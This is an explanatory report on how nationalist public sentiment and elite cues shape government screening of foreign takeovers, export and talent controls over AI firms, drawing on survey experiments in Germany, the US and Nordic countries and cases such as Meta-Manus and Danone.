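# How nationalist public sentiment shapes state control over AI firms and talent

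## What powers do governments have over AI firms and their staff, and what is nationalist sentiment?

Governments can block the sale of a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), restrict who uses its products, and limit where its engineers work or travel. Over the past decade, many governments have widened these powers, often amid public argument about foreign ownership. It is unclear how much public feeling, rather than officials' own reasons, caused particular decisions.

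In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for users. A Chinese team had founded Manus and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) puts the valuation above $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's top planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Its one-line public statement did not name Meta (ABC News, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). Beijing had also reportedly barred two co-founders from leaving the country (Nanyang Technological University, *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus*, 2026). In August Manus said it would operate independently again (China Daily, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026).

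The NDRC gave no explanation for its decision on Manus, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Researchers must therefore use indirect evidence to judge whether public anger played a part, as they must for many decisions of this kind. Manus is also unusual because it develops AI. Several of the best documented disputes involve chip makers, messaging services or cloud companies. Their lessons apply to AI only by analogy, and least reliably to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

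### Nationalist sentiment, techno-nationalism and economic populism

Nationalist sentiment is public feeling that a country should keep its firms, technology or people from foreigners, or put them ahead of foreigners. It need not involve advanced technology. Bauerle Danzman and Meunier's *The Big Screen* traces the French system for reviewing foreign purchases to a 2005 rumour that PepsiCo would buy Danone, a dairy company. In January 2021 the French government said it would block a Canadian company from buying Carrefour, a supermarket chain and the country's largest employer, although the buyer planned to invest €2.9 billion in it. A pollster could measure nationalist sentiment by asking, "Should the government stop foreign companies from buying our well-known companies?"

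Techno-nationalism is the view that a country's security and standing depend on its own control of key technologies. A survey could measure it by asking, "How important is it to national security that our own companies make the most advanced computer chips and AI?" A person can answer "very important" without disliking foreigners or caring much who owns the supermarkets.

Economic populism is public feeling against large firms and the rich, whatever their nationality. A pollster might measure it by asking, "Do the biggest technology companies have too much power?"

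A pollster might ask only whether the government was right to stop an American technology giant from buying a local cloud company. One respondent might say yes because the buyer is foreign, another because government services run on the company's servers, and a third because they dislike giant corporations, including local ones. The published percentage combines all three, and a newspaper may well report it as nationalism. A better survey varies one feature of the deal at a time. People who reject a foreign giant but accept an equally large domestic one are responding to nationality, while people who reject both are responding to size. People who object to the sale of a chip maker but not a biscuit factory care about the technology. Even this design has trouble classifying respondents who hold two of these views, and many probably do.

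Officials also mix these ideas. Kak and West's *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI* examines the arguments that US governments made between 2019 and 2023 for public spending on AI. The case for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States, rested mainly on competition with China and secure supply chains. Plans for a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power for researchers, grew out of a concern closer to economic populism, that a few companies held most of the means to do AI research. But Kak and West observe that its supporters were also starting to use the language of an arms race.

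Polls also don't show whether an opinion began with the public or was shaped by elites. Bottom-up pressure is public demand that arises first and that officials then respond to, while elite cues are signals from politicians, firms or media that shape public opinion. If a minister spends a month calling a takeover a threat and a poll then finds that most people want to stop it, the result may mostly reflect the minister's influence. Public hostility toward a rival, whether it began with voters or their leaders, can also hinder safety cooperation, meaning joint work or agreements between governments to reduce dangers from advanced AI. It can shrink a government's win-set, the range of international agreements it could get its own country to accept.

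### Ownership, products and people

Corporate intervention means any state act aimed at a particular firm. Its most common form today is investment screening, in which a government reviews foreign investments and takeovers and can block them, attach conditions or undo them. Older ways of controlling ownership include equity caps, which bar all foreign investors from holding more than a set share of any firm in an industry, and golden shares, which give the state outsized voting rights in one strategic company. Screeners instead judge one deal at a time, which lets most investment through but, as Bauerle Danzman and Meunier argue, also leaves more room for interpretation and misuse. A government can also order an existing owner to sell, as the United States ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to give up TikTok in 2020, or buy an asset itself. Hungary recently gave the state a right to acquire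 an asset on the terms it has just denied to a foreign investor.

States control access to products mainly through export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. American law also applies these controls inside the country, through the deemed export rule. If an American chip company shows controlled designs to a foreign engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country, and the company may need a licence. The rule does not apply to permanent residents. A US directive of June 2026 also restricted access by nationality, temporarily suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American lab Anthropic, for all foreign nationals. CSIS's *The Kyndryl-Solvinity Case* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that the episode shook foreign confidence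 in American technology.

The deemed-export rule is also a form of talent control, meaning a rule on where skilled people may work or travel, or what they may access, based on their nationality or expertise. The most familiar talent controls are visa rules, which determine which foreign researchers can join a country's labs. Exit bans stop people from leaving a country. Talent control overlaps with technology control because much valuable knowledge is in people's heads. Zhou notes, for example, that Chinese regulators may require approval before training methods and related know-how go abroad.

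### How a screening review runs

Three government bodies that review foreign investment recur in disputes over technology firms. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which President Ford created in 1975, is made up of government departments and agencies. The Dutch Investment Screening Bureau (BTI) is part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. China's office of the working mechanism for foreign investment security review sits within the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which leads the mechanism jointly with the Ministry of Commerce. All three reviews follow roughly the same sequence.

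In China, the parties to a foreign investment must file with the government before they carry out the deal if it concerns the military sector, or if a foreigner would gain control of a business in a field such as energy, finance, information technology or "key technologies". Under Chinese rules, an investor has control if it holds more than half of the shares, or a smaller stake that lets it materially influence the firm's decisions, personnel, finances or technology. American law also covers some investments that give the investor no control, if the target handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Some filings with CFIUS are compulsory, but companies often file voluntarily because the government can reopen a deal that it never reviewed.

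Officials then examine the buyer and the target. In China, according to Zhou, they have 15 business days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which the office may extend. The three stages can take 105 business days, or about five months, before any extension. CFIUS has 45 days for its review and normally another 45 for an investigation, a stage most deals never reach.

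The systems differ in who makes the final decision. CFIUS can clear a deal or negotiate conditions with the parties, but only the president can prohibit one. The BTI advises a politician, who decides. In May 2026 Willemijn Aerdts, the Dutch state secretary for the digital economy, followed the BTI's advice and stopped the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider. China's office issues the decision itself. If the parties have already completed the deal, it can order them to dispose of the shares or restore the position before the deal, as happened with Manus.

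Rights of appeal differ the most between countries. China's Foreign Investment Law of 2019 makes the result of a security review final. In the United States, courts cannot review the president's findings, but companies can challenge the procedure. In 2012 President Obama ordered the Chinese-owned Ralls Corporation to give up four wind farms near a naval air station in Oregon, and a federal appeals court later held that the government had to give Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond to it. In the Netherlands, the parties can object to the ministry and then go to court.

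None of these procedures includes a step for public opinion, but it can still influence decisions because most countries do not define national security in law. Bauerle Danzman and Meunier (2023), in *Mapping the Characteristics of Foreign Investment Screening Mechanisms*, call the term purposively vague. American presidents have applied it to cases as different as wind farms beside a military base and the personal data that ByteDance held on TikTok's users. The vagueness lets governments adapt to new threats, but it also lets interest groups present ordinary protectionism as security. An elected politician ruling on an unpopular buyer can therefore take the public's mood into account without having to admit it.

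### The European Union's rules

The EU does not decide on individual deals. Its first framework, adopted in 2019, set up a way for member states and the European Commission to exchange information and raise concerns about member states' cases. By the time the EU came to revise it, nearly every member state had its own screening system. A&O Shearman's *Navigating in the dark* reports one in every state, with only Cyprus's not yet in operation.

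The revision therefore mainly sets minimum standards for screening systems that already exist. Every state must screen investments in a common list of sensitive sectors, which includes AI, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). The requirement also covers foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary inside the EU. According to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026), states must have at least 15 months after completion to call in deals that nobody notified, and some national systems allow up to five years. States can still adopt stricter rules, and each state alone makes the final decision on its own cases.

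According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026), negotiators reached a deal on 11 December 2025, Parliament adopted the text on 19 May 2026, the Council followed on 8 June, and the regulation entered into force on 16 July. It does not yet bind member states' screening practice. They have until 17 January 2028 to bring their laws into line, according to Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026).

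### How common screening has become

Governments screened foreign investment before the current wave. Bauerle Danzman and Meunier cite a 2017 estimate by Mistura and Roulet that about 70 percent of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had screened foreign projects thirty years earlier, and that fewer than one in six still did. Under the old systems, governments usually assessed whether an investment would bring the country a net economic benefit. They dropped these systems as they began to compete for foreign capital.

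The number of countries screening foreign investment then rose again, this time on national security grounds. *World Investment Report 2026* (2026), from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, counts 52 economies with such screening in 2025, up from 21 in 2016. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2023) reported UNCTAD's figure for 2022 as 37, so growth has not slowed since. The UNCTAD counts and the OECD percentages can't be combined into a single trend, because the OECD figures cover only a few dozen rich countries, the UNCTAD figures cover the whole world, and the two measure different kinds of screening. The OECD share for 2017, fewer than one in six, amounts to at most five members, while UNCTAD had already counted 21 economies the year before.

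Governments rarely reject the investments they screen. UNCTAD found that officials in 22 countries, not including China, had rejected 60 of 9,503 screened projects. That rate overstates the usual risk because 50 of the 60 rejections were in Moldova, where the law also covers investments already in operation. In the other 21 countries, officials rejected 10 of 9,351 projects, or about one in a thousand.

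| Country | Period | Screened | Blocked | Allowed with conditions | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 | 325 | 2 | 16 | 19 |
| Netherlands | 2025 | 76 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Germany | 2025 | 339 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 2024/25 | 1,086 | 0 | 17 | 5 |
| France | 2024 | 337 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Moldova | 2025 | 152 | 50 | 16 | 0 |

*Source: UNCTAD. Countries count cases differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.*

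The low rejection rate understates the effect on investment, because companies can withdraw a deal once they sense trouble, and UNCTAD warns that others never try. It also means that the blocked deals that make headlines are a tiny and unrepresentative sample. A researcher who looks only at them will find public anger in nearly every case but won't learn how often deals went ahead despite it.

Bauerle Danzman and Meunier suggest, but do not test, three possible reasons why investment screening spread: a popular backlash against globalisation, arguments among foreign-policy elites that economic and national security had merged, and a shift in world politics that strained the post-war liberal order. They also note that large companies did not strongly oppose screening, even though it imposes costs on them, and that support in legislatures often crossed party lines. These findings fit poorly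 with explanations based on business lobbying. Governments did not turn against foreign money in general, since 73 percent of the investment measures they adopted in 2025 favoured investors, by UNCTAD's count.

### Outbound investment

Until recently, investment screening covered only money coming in. The United States now also regulates money going out, on the theory that American capital and expertise could strengthen a rival's technology. A 2023 executive order set up the programme, and its rules took effect in January 2025. They prohibit some American investments in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. The COINS Act of 2025 (Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act) put the programme into statute, added supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and extended the list of countries.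 A&O Shearman expected the Treasury to issue the detailed regulations in late 2026 or early 2027.

China launched its own comprehensive outbound screening regime in June 2026, two months after the Manus order. CSIS sees it as a tool of retaliation that could curtail business in other countries, such as chip manufacturing in Europe. The Manus order relied on older inbound rules, which let Chinese officials treat a company headquartered in Singapore as Chinese. Beijing can now intervene both when a foreigner buys a Chinese technology firm and when a Chinese firm invests abroad.

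## How does the public judge foreign ownership of companies?

Surveys in Europe and the United States show that people judge a foreign purchase largely by the buyer's home country. They accept investors from friendly democracies much more readily than investors from China or Russia, and promises of jobs only partly reduce the difference. It is harder to tell why, which matters because someone who fears spying might accept a deal with safeguards, while someone who simply dislikes Chinese companies would not.

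### The price of a Chinese buyer

The most detailed evidence comes from Germany. Kaeppel, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Facts Fail*, placed an experiment in the 2023 wave of a long-running, representative household survey, with 2,365 adults taking part. They first asked people to rate the effects of Chinese investment and to guess how much of the foreign investment in Germany came from China, the United States, other EU countries and the rest of the world. They then sorted households at random into four groups:

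- 608 people saw the official shares next to their own guesses, and a chart that ranked China thirteenth among investor countries.
- 580 people read a text in which unnamed "politicians and experts" warned that Chinese buyers might move jobs and key technologies to China and make Germany politically dependent.
- 564 people read a text in which "politicians and experts" praised Chinese investment for opening up China's market, securing jobs and reducing dependence on countries such as the United States and Russia.
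- 613 people, the control group, read nothing.

Everyone then answered the same questions about foreign investors, including a conjoint experiment in which they repeatedly saw two invented proposals to invest in a German company and picked the one they preferred. The proposals varied at random in the investor's home (China, the United States or another EU country), whether the investor was private or state-owned, whether the German company was high-tech or low-tech, and whether the stake was above or below half. For example, a respondent might choose between a private Chinese firm buying a minority stake in a high-tech company and a state-owned American firm taking over a low-tech one.

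A single choice like this reveals little about the effect of nationality, because the two proposals differ in several ways at once. But across 17,048 proposals, Chinese investors were state-owned, or wanted a majority stake, about as often as European ones. Those differences cancel out, so if people still pick Chinese proposals less often, the country name must be the reason. This gap, called the average marginal component effect, was nearly 40 percentage points for Chinese investors and about 20 for American ones in the control group, compared with investors from other EU countries. Respondents had to choose one proposal from each pair, so the average success rate was 50 percent. If the three origins came up equally often, respondents picked roughly 70 percent of the EU proposals, 50 percent of the American ones and 30 percent of the Chinese ones. A majority stake lowered a proposal's chance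 of being chosen by about 13 percentage points, and state ownership lowered it by about 5.

The experiment separates the effect of an investor's nationality from the other features on the screen, but it can't separate the reasons behind that effect. A respondent who reads "China" may think of one-party rule, industrial espionage, closed Chinese markets or poor-quality phones, and all of these contribute to the 40 points.

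Kaeppel and colleagues also measured the penalty in jobs. They asked people to imagine a German company with 500 employees that was about to go bankrupt. A buyer from another EU country promised to save 250 jobs, and respondents said how many a Chinese buyer would have to save for its offer to be equally attractive. The control group's average answer was 363, and when the rival buyer was American it was 344. If we round these to 350, a Chinese buyer must save 100 more jobs than its rival, which is 40 percent more and a fifth of the workforce. If the Chinese company promised to save 340, the average respondent would still prefer the European offer, even though 90 more people would lose their jobs.

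The figure is rough. The true average penalty may be larger, because respondents could not enter a number above 500 even if they would refuse a Chinese buyer on any terms. But the jobs were hypothetical and belonged to other people, and employees of a real bankrupt company might demand much less to accept a Chinese buyer.

### Correcting the facts

On average, respondents guessed that 33 percent of foreign investment in Germany came from China, while the official figure was about 1 percent. Their guesses were closer for the United States (25 percent, against an actual 19) and far too low for other EU countries (29 percent, against 50). The question format probably explains part of the error, since respondents who had no idea and split the total evenly among the four origins would have given China 25 percent. People who overestimated China's share by more also tended to see Chinese investment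 as more harmful, but the correlation was weak, at about −0.15.

Some German opposition to Chinese investors may come from a belief that China is buying up the country, since seeing the official figures reassured people somewhat. Those who saw the figures rated the effects of Chinese investment on jobs and innovation about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the control group did, or roughly half a point on an eleven-point scale. The favourable text had a smaller effect. The warnings had no measurable effect on these ratings, perhaps because opinions were already low, but they improved people's view of American investment.

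But none of the three treatments changed which investor people chose. Neither the penalty for Chinese investors nor the number of jobs a Chinese buyer had to save differed significantly across the four groups. Support for an investment agreement between Germany and China did not change either. Kaeppel and colleagues conclude that people can learn that an investment is useful and still not want it, because their objection is political.

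The official figures also improved people's views of American and European investment, and American investment gained more than Chinese. Both the paired choices and the jobs question compare a Chinese company with a Western one, so information that makes every investor look better would barely change the comparison. The question about an investment agreement is a better test because it concerns China alone. The estimated effect on that question was close to zero, at 0.045 standard deviations, although the margin of error extends to about 0.17. The finding of little effect is therefore fairly convincing for a single, brief correction, but it does not show what years of accurate reporting might do.

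### Americans, Chinese and Nordic respondents

Americans rank investors in a similar way. *Untethered Sentiments* (Kim and Österberg, 2025) surveyed 1,500 people in ten US states between December 2024 and January 2025 and asked whether investment from a randomly chosen country was good for the American economy. For China, 39 percent said yes, compared with 50 percent for Saudi Arabia, 53 percent for an unnamed foreign country, 56 percent for South Korea, 63 percent for Germany and 64 percent for Japan. The overall margin of error is about 8 points, so the low score for China is reliable but the exact order of the others is not. Kim and Österberg's employer, the Korea Economic Institute of America, is a registered agent of a South Korean public body and has an interest in how Americans see Korean companies.

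A decade earlier, Chilton, Milner and Tingley (2017), in *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,010 Americans and 1,659 Chinese adults. Each person read descriptions of five invented takeovers, one at a time, and decided whether their government should block each one. The descriptions varied the buyer's country, its ownership, the size of the target, unemployment in the target's industry, the industry's risk to national security, and whether the buyer's country let foreign companies make similar purchases. The Chinese version left out the buyer's country and the security risk because, shortly before that survey began, the researchers were refused legal approval for questions that highlighted national security or rivalry with other countries.

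Kim and Österberg adapted this experiment for their own survey, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Change in the deal | Germany, 2023 | US, 2015 | US, 2024–25 | China, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese buyer instead of an American (Germany) or Japanese (US) one | −20 | −10 | −19 | – |
| State-owned instead of private buyer | −5 | −1 | −1 | about 0 |
| Buyer's country bans similar purchases | – | −16 | −7 | −19 |
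| Target's industry has high unemployment | – | +2 | +3 | +7 |

*Change in support for the deal, in percentage points. Sources: Kaeppel and colleagues; Chilton and colleagues; Kim and Österberg. Germans chose between two proposals, while the others judged one deal at a time.*

The gap between how Americans judged Chinese and Japanese buyers almost doubled between the two experiments. American distrust of China may have grown over the decade, but the later survey covered only ten states. Its sample scenario also described the target company as important to national security, which may have made people more suspicious of Chinese buyers.

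The Nordic public is more relaxed about foreign investment in general. *The Nordic shift*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes a survey by the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs of almost 5,000 people in Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden. Positive views of foreign investment outnumbered negative ones by 31 percent to 17 percent. Everywhere except Iceland, people preferred EU investors to Chinese or Russian ones, and they viewed Russian investors slightly less favorably than Chinese ones. Respondents in all five countries were most opposed to foreign investment in natural resources, wherever the investor came from, and they minded Chinese and Russian investment less in retail than in technology or infrastructure.

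Younger people worry less about foreign investors, both in the Nordic countries and in the United States. *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (Kleinberg, 2024) found that 21 percent of Americans under 30 saw foreign investment as a threat to national security in November 2023, compared with 58 percent of those aged 60 or older. The gap between parties was similar, with 64 percent of Republicans and 32 percent of Democrats seeing a threat.

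### Why the buyer's country matters

National security is the reason people give most readily for opposing foreign ownership. Among Nordic respondents who disliked Chinese investment, 67 percent cited security concerns and control over natural resources. In Germany, 64 percent thought Chinese investment was bad for the country's political autonomy, while only about a quarter of the control group thought it was bad for jobs. In the 2015 American experiment, opposition rose by 11 points if the buyer's country was described as a security threat, but by only 4 if it was described as an economic competitor. Opposition rose by 17 points if the target's industry was described as posing a "high" risk to national security, but this result is weaker evidence because respondents who are told a deal is a high security risk have nearly been told to block it.

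Distrust of authoritarian governments is hard to separate from fear for security, since the countries that Western publics fear most are authoritarian. Americans in 2015 were 12 points more willing to accept a buyer from an unnamed democracy than one from an unnamed non-democracy, and in Kim and Österberg's survey the gap was 20 points. But state ownership reduced acceptance of a buyer by only 1 point in both American experiments, which suggests that people's main fear is not that a foreign government would control the company. In Germany, state ownership counted against Chinese companies more than others in three of the four groups, but the difference in the control group was small and not statistically significant. Respondents may assume that Beijing can direct a private Chinese company as easily as a state-owned one.

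The difference between eastern and western Germany also suggests that politics shapes opinion. People in the former East Germany were less negative about Chinese investment than other Germans, by about 0.6 to 0.7 points on the eleven-point scale, though the two groups viewed EU investment in much the same way. Few large Chinese investments have gone to the east, but differences in exposure explain only 10 to 30 percent of the gap. Kaeppel and colleagues attribute part of the rest to the region's ideological legacy.

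Reciprocity, the wish to treat other countries as they treat one's own, has a large effect and can look like nationalism in a poll. In 2015 Americans were 16 points more likely to block a purchase if the buyer's country banned American companies from making similar ones. For Chinese respondents the figure was 19 points. A treaty that opened the other country's market had a much smaller effect in the buyer's favor, 1 point among Americans and 5 among Chinese respondents. In a follow-up with 838 Americans, Chilton and colleagues found signs that people are readier to punish a closed country than to reward an open one, although the difference was statistically significant in only two of four comparisons. China restricts foreign investment heavily, and the German experiment did not mention market access, so some of its 40-point penalty may be a response to those restrictions.

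A promise of jobs changes few minds about foreign investment, but past job losses seem to matter a good deal. Kim and Österberg asked whether people would support restrictions on foreign investment even if the investment created jobs for American workers, and 34.5 percent said yes and 34.4 percent no. Even among those who believed that foreign investment creates jobs, 29 percent would restrict it. Feng, Kerner and Sumner (2019), in *Quitting globalization*, asked Americans to respond to a statement about "business investment", "foreign business investment" or "Chinese business investment", with the wording chosen at random. People were less enthusiastic about foreign investment than about investment in general, and least enthusiastic about Chinese investment. These gaps were wider in places that had lost more jobs to trade.

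Feng and colleagues also found that nationalists and non-nationalists differed less in those places. Together, the two findings suggest that where factories closed, people who were not especially nationalistic came to share the nationalists' suspicion of foreign firms. Local decline may produce opposition that looks like nationalism but began as an economic grievance. That would also help explain why a new investor's promise to save jobs does so little to win people over, since the grievance is about jobs already lost.

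Prejudice is the hardest explanation to test. General hostility toward Asian companies does not fit the American data, since Japanese buyers did better than unnamed foreign ones in both surveys. But none of these experiments can rule out hostility toward Chinese people in particular. A general preference for one's own neighbours clearly plays some part. Germans penalised American investors by 20 points, half the 40-point penalty for Chinese investors, although the United States is a democratic ally that poses no comparable threat. Fear of China's government would then account for most of the other half at best.

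No single explanation covers all of this. Political distrust of the investor's home country seems to be the main reason Chinese buyers are so much less popular than others, and a sense of unfair treatment is a strong second. The evidence for prejudice is mostly the part of the gap that other explanations don't account for. An experiment that described Chinese buyers with and without security safeguards, or with and without open markets at home, could help separate these explanations.

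### Nationalism, technology and large companies

These surveys measure nationalist sentiment only in part. None of the three conjoint experiments included a domestic buyer, so they show how people rank foreign buyers but not how much they prefer their own country's firms. The wording experiment by Feng and colleagues comes closer because it compares foreign investment with investment in general. The conjoint experiments also did not vary the buyer's size, which would help separate nationalism from economic populism. Chilton and colleagues did vary the target's size. Chinese respondents were 11 points more likely to block the purchase of a large national company than of a small local one, but for Americans the difference was 1 point.

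Evidence for techno-nationalism is mixed. In the German experiment, people were about 7 points more likely to pick a proposal to invest in a high-tech company than in a low-tech one. If they wanted to keep advanced technology out of foreign hands, one would expect the opposite, although the figure averages over all investors. Americans also liked new foreign high-tech factories slightly better than foreign investment in general. This was true even for China, with 46 percent saying that Chinese high-tech plants were good for the economy and 39 percent saying so of Chinese investment as a whole. However, a new factory brings technology into the country, unlike a takeover, which may let it leave. In Kleinberg's poll, 67 percent of Americans wanted the government to tightly control the transfer of technology to foreign companies, but only 42 percent wanted to restrict foreign investment.

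The pattern extends from foreign owners to foreign sellers, which matters because people who may have no view on who owns a chip company still have to choose a phone. *Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Oxford, used a survey experiment to study whom people in Britain would buy technology from as the United States and China compete. It found that they prefer products from friendly countries, a preference known as "friendshoring".

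Singer also ran a study in Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips. Some people believe this "silicon shield" protects the island because other countries depend on its factories. Singer found that competition from an adversary made people more willing to bear the economic costs of keeping such a position. Similarly, people in the German study accepted job losses to avoid a Chinese owner. The Taiwan result also suggests that officials can't count on high costs to weaken public support for restrictions while a rivalry lasts.

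### What the surveys cannot show about AI firms

None of these researchers asked about the sale of an AI company. The German experiment used the label "high-tech" without specifying whether the company made medical scanners or language models. Its jobs question concerned a medium-sized, nearly bankrupt company, where layoffs are the obvious worry. With a frontier lab, people might care more about who controls its models or has access to its users' data, and there is no equivalent of the 100 jobs for measuring how much that matters to them. The surveys also deal mainly with ownership, not with whether foreigners should be allowed to use a model or work in a lab, although Kleinberg's question about technology transfer comes close.

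The evidence on Chinese opinion is even thinner. Kaeppel and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 people in China in August 2024, and more than 80 percent thought German investment was good for the country. But respondents may have been reluctant to criticise government policy, and Germany is not China's main rival. Chilton and colleagues could not name the buyer's country in their survey. These surveys therefore give no direct evidence on whether the Chinese public would have wanted to stop an American company from buying Manus.

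Survey respondents also have nothing at stake when they block a hypothetical takeover, unlike the owners and employees in a real deal. Americans in Kim and Österberg's experiment would have blocked 73 percent of the takeovers they read about, while the US government blocked fewer than 1 percent of the real deals it screened in 2024.

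## Does public feeling move governments, or do governments shape public feeling?

Governments block far fewer foreign takeovers than survey respondents would, but public feeling could still influence which deals officials stop, or how strict they make the rules. Politicians can also stir up public feeling and then cite it as a reason to act. Most of the useful evidence on whether governments follow public feeling or shape it comes from the spread of investment screening in rich democracies and the Chinese government's handling of nationalist anger.

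### Three explanations for the spread of screening

Bauerle Danzman and Meunier propose three untested explanations: a backlash from below, security arguments made by elites, and geopolitical change. Each has something in its favour.

Public backlash over jobs may push governments to restrict foreign investment. Such investment can widen inequality and make employment less stable in rich countries, and the low-skilled workers most likely to lose from it tend to support restrictions. Strong unions can press politicians to adopt them. The surveys show that many other voters distrust Chinese buyers. But screening rules are obscure and technical, officials apply them in secret, and a politician probably wins more votes by opening a foreign-owned factory than by tightening a review threshold. Governments also tightened their rules in countries where unions are weak.

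The elite explanation fits the content of the rules better. Officials once worried mainly about foreign owners of defence contractors, but they now also worry about food, personal data, infrastructure and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Among countries that screen only listed sectors, the average list grew from just under four sectors in 2007 to ten in 2021. Many governments tightened their rules during the Covid pandemic, often in similar ways. Bauerle Danzman and Meunier attribute the similarity to civil servants who had already been working on stricter screening and saw an opportunity.

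Geopolitical change best explains the timing. The United States expanded its screening after investors arrived from the oil-exporting countries in the 1970s, from Japan in the 1980s and from China in the 2000s. Fear of a new investor country may fade as its purchases become routine. Japanese investment is now among the most welcome in Kim and Österberg's American survey, although Japan, unlike China, was an ally throughout. But this explanation doesn't establish whether public feeling moves governments or the reverse, because a new investor country can alarm voters and officials at the same time.

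*Naïve no more* (Bauerle Danzman and Meunier, 2023), a later comparison of EU countries' screening systems, argues that research spending and closeness to Russia explain the differences better than Chinese investment or public debt do. Countries with more technology to lose, or a more threatening neighbour, have more reason to screen. That fits the elite and geopolitical explanations, but the comparison did not include public opinion, and people who live near Russia presumably worry about it too.

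### What European officials wanted

*Behind the screen* (Chan and Meunier, 2021), a study of the EU's first screening framework, is the closest thing to a direct test. Chan and Meunier interviewed 24 senior officials from the European Commission, the European Parliament and national governments. Each official rated each of the 28 member states' support for the framework when the Commission proposed it in 2017, on a five-point scale from "oppose" to "support", and explained the ratings.

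Chan and Meunier compared these ratings with the size of each country's high-technology industry, measured by value added, output and exports. With only 28 countries, an ordinary regression can't control for all the other differences between them, so Chan and Meunier used machine learning to predict each country's technology level from characteristics such as its GDP, education and research spending. On all three measures, countries with more high-technology industry than predicted were also more supportive. The total amount of Chinese investment in a country did not predict its position.

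The interviews suggest that the sector of investment explains this. In Bulgaria and Cyprus, Chinese and Russian money went largely into real estate, which worried few officials. Elsewhere, officials said that Chinese purchases in strategic sectors had pushed their governments towards screening. Chan and Meunier had no investment figures by sector, so this part of their argument relies on what officials told them.

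These results favour the explanation that officials acted on their own concerns. Trade specialists negotiated the framework quickly in technical working groups, and EU policymakers reported no corporate lobbying. Guarding technology most closely also does not match public preferences, at least in Germany, where people in the survey experiment preferred foreign investment in high-tech companies to investment in low-tech ones.

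But Chan and Meunier did not measure public opinion, and officials have an interest in presenting their decisions as reasoned. In Germany, the sequence of events does not show whether voters or ministers first became alarmed about Chinese investment. Until 2016, politicians there often welcomed Chinese buyers as rescuers of family firms whose owners were retiring. That year the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought Kuka, a German robot manufacturer, for €4.5 billion, and another Chinese company tried to buy Aixtron, which makes chip equipment. The German government let the Kuka deal through, while American authorities stopped the Aixtron deal because the company had a US subsidiary. According to Chan and Meunier, the two cases alerted the German government and public to Chinese investment in high technology. Germany tightened its rules on foreign investment in 2017 and again in 2018.

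### The Danone rumour

In July 2005 Danone's shares rose 16.5 percent in two days on speculation that PepsiCo would bid for it. The French prime minister, Dominique de Villepin, called the dairy company one of France's industrial "jewels" and promised to defend the country's interests. PepsiCo then told the stock market regulator that it was not preparing a bid, as The Irish Times reported in *Danone shares drop by 7.5%*. The government nevertheless promoted a list of protected sectors under the slogan "economic patriotism", and in December it issued a decree that required approval for foreign purchases in 11 sectors. Bauerle Danzman and Meunier attribute the decree to the rumour.

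American diplomats in Paris saw it differently at the time. US Embassy Paris' *Economic Patriotism, Economic Intelligence, and Protecting France's Corporate "Jewels"* (2005), a confidential cable, traces the policy to a 2003 report by the member of parliament Bernard Carayon for the previous prime minister. France had revised its foreign investment rules three times since then. A second cable, US Embassy Paris' *France to Implement EU Takeover Directive*, cites the EU's internal market commissioner as saying in September 2005 that France had kept the Commission informed of its plans over the past year. Officials were therefore working on the decree well before the public anger over Danone.

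The decree did not protect Danone either. It mostly covered sectors related to defence, along with casinos, and the law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out that yoghurt was not on the list. The omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because EU law allowed restrictions only for reasons such as defence and public order, so the government may have wanted a longer list. Even this one drew a legal challenge from the Commission in April 2006, according to Eurofound's *New legislation aimed at regulating takeover bids*.

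Villepin's motives were partly electoral. The embassy thought his defence of Danone owed as much to "political opportunism" as to any belief that the company was strategic. French voters feared unemployment and outsourcing, and the embassy believed he hoped to head off labour unrest that autumn. The economist Élie Cohen said Danone itself had orchestrated the campaign. The American diplomats were not neutral, since they disliked French restrictions on American buyers, but they had little reason to mislead their own government about the dates. Most likely, public worry about jobs was real, Danone and the prime minister directed it at a foreign bidder, and the uproar drew more attention to an existing plan and perhaps sped it up.

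Lin (2026), in *Nationality Backlash*, argues that politicians blame foreign firms for the conduct of the firms' home countries in order to win votes and put pressure on those countries. Lin examined 49 bills and resolutions about foreign multinationals in the US Congress of 2019–2020. Members whose 2020 races were decided by less than ten percentage points were more likely to have sponsored or co-sponsored at least one. Simply facing election that year made no significant difference, which suggests that the threat of losing matters. But members in close races may sponsor more bills of every kind, which Lin does not control for. Sponsoring a bill is also easy and very different from blocking a deal.

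Lin calls this a top-down process, but it works only if politicians expect voters to respond. Elite cues and pressure from voters can therefore both shape the same decision.

### Public anger in an authoritarian state

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, but they have other reasons to care about nationalist feeling. The Communist Party presents itself as the defender of the nation, so visibly backing down can damage it. Nationalism can also provide an outlet for discontent. Stevens (2025) argues in *Gripped by fear* that because citizens cannot express their everyday grievances by voting, the party-state turns those grievances against foreign enemies.

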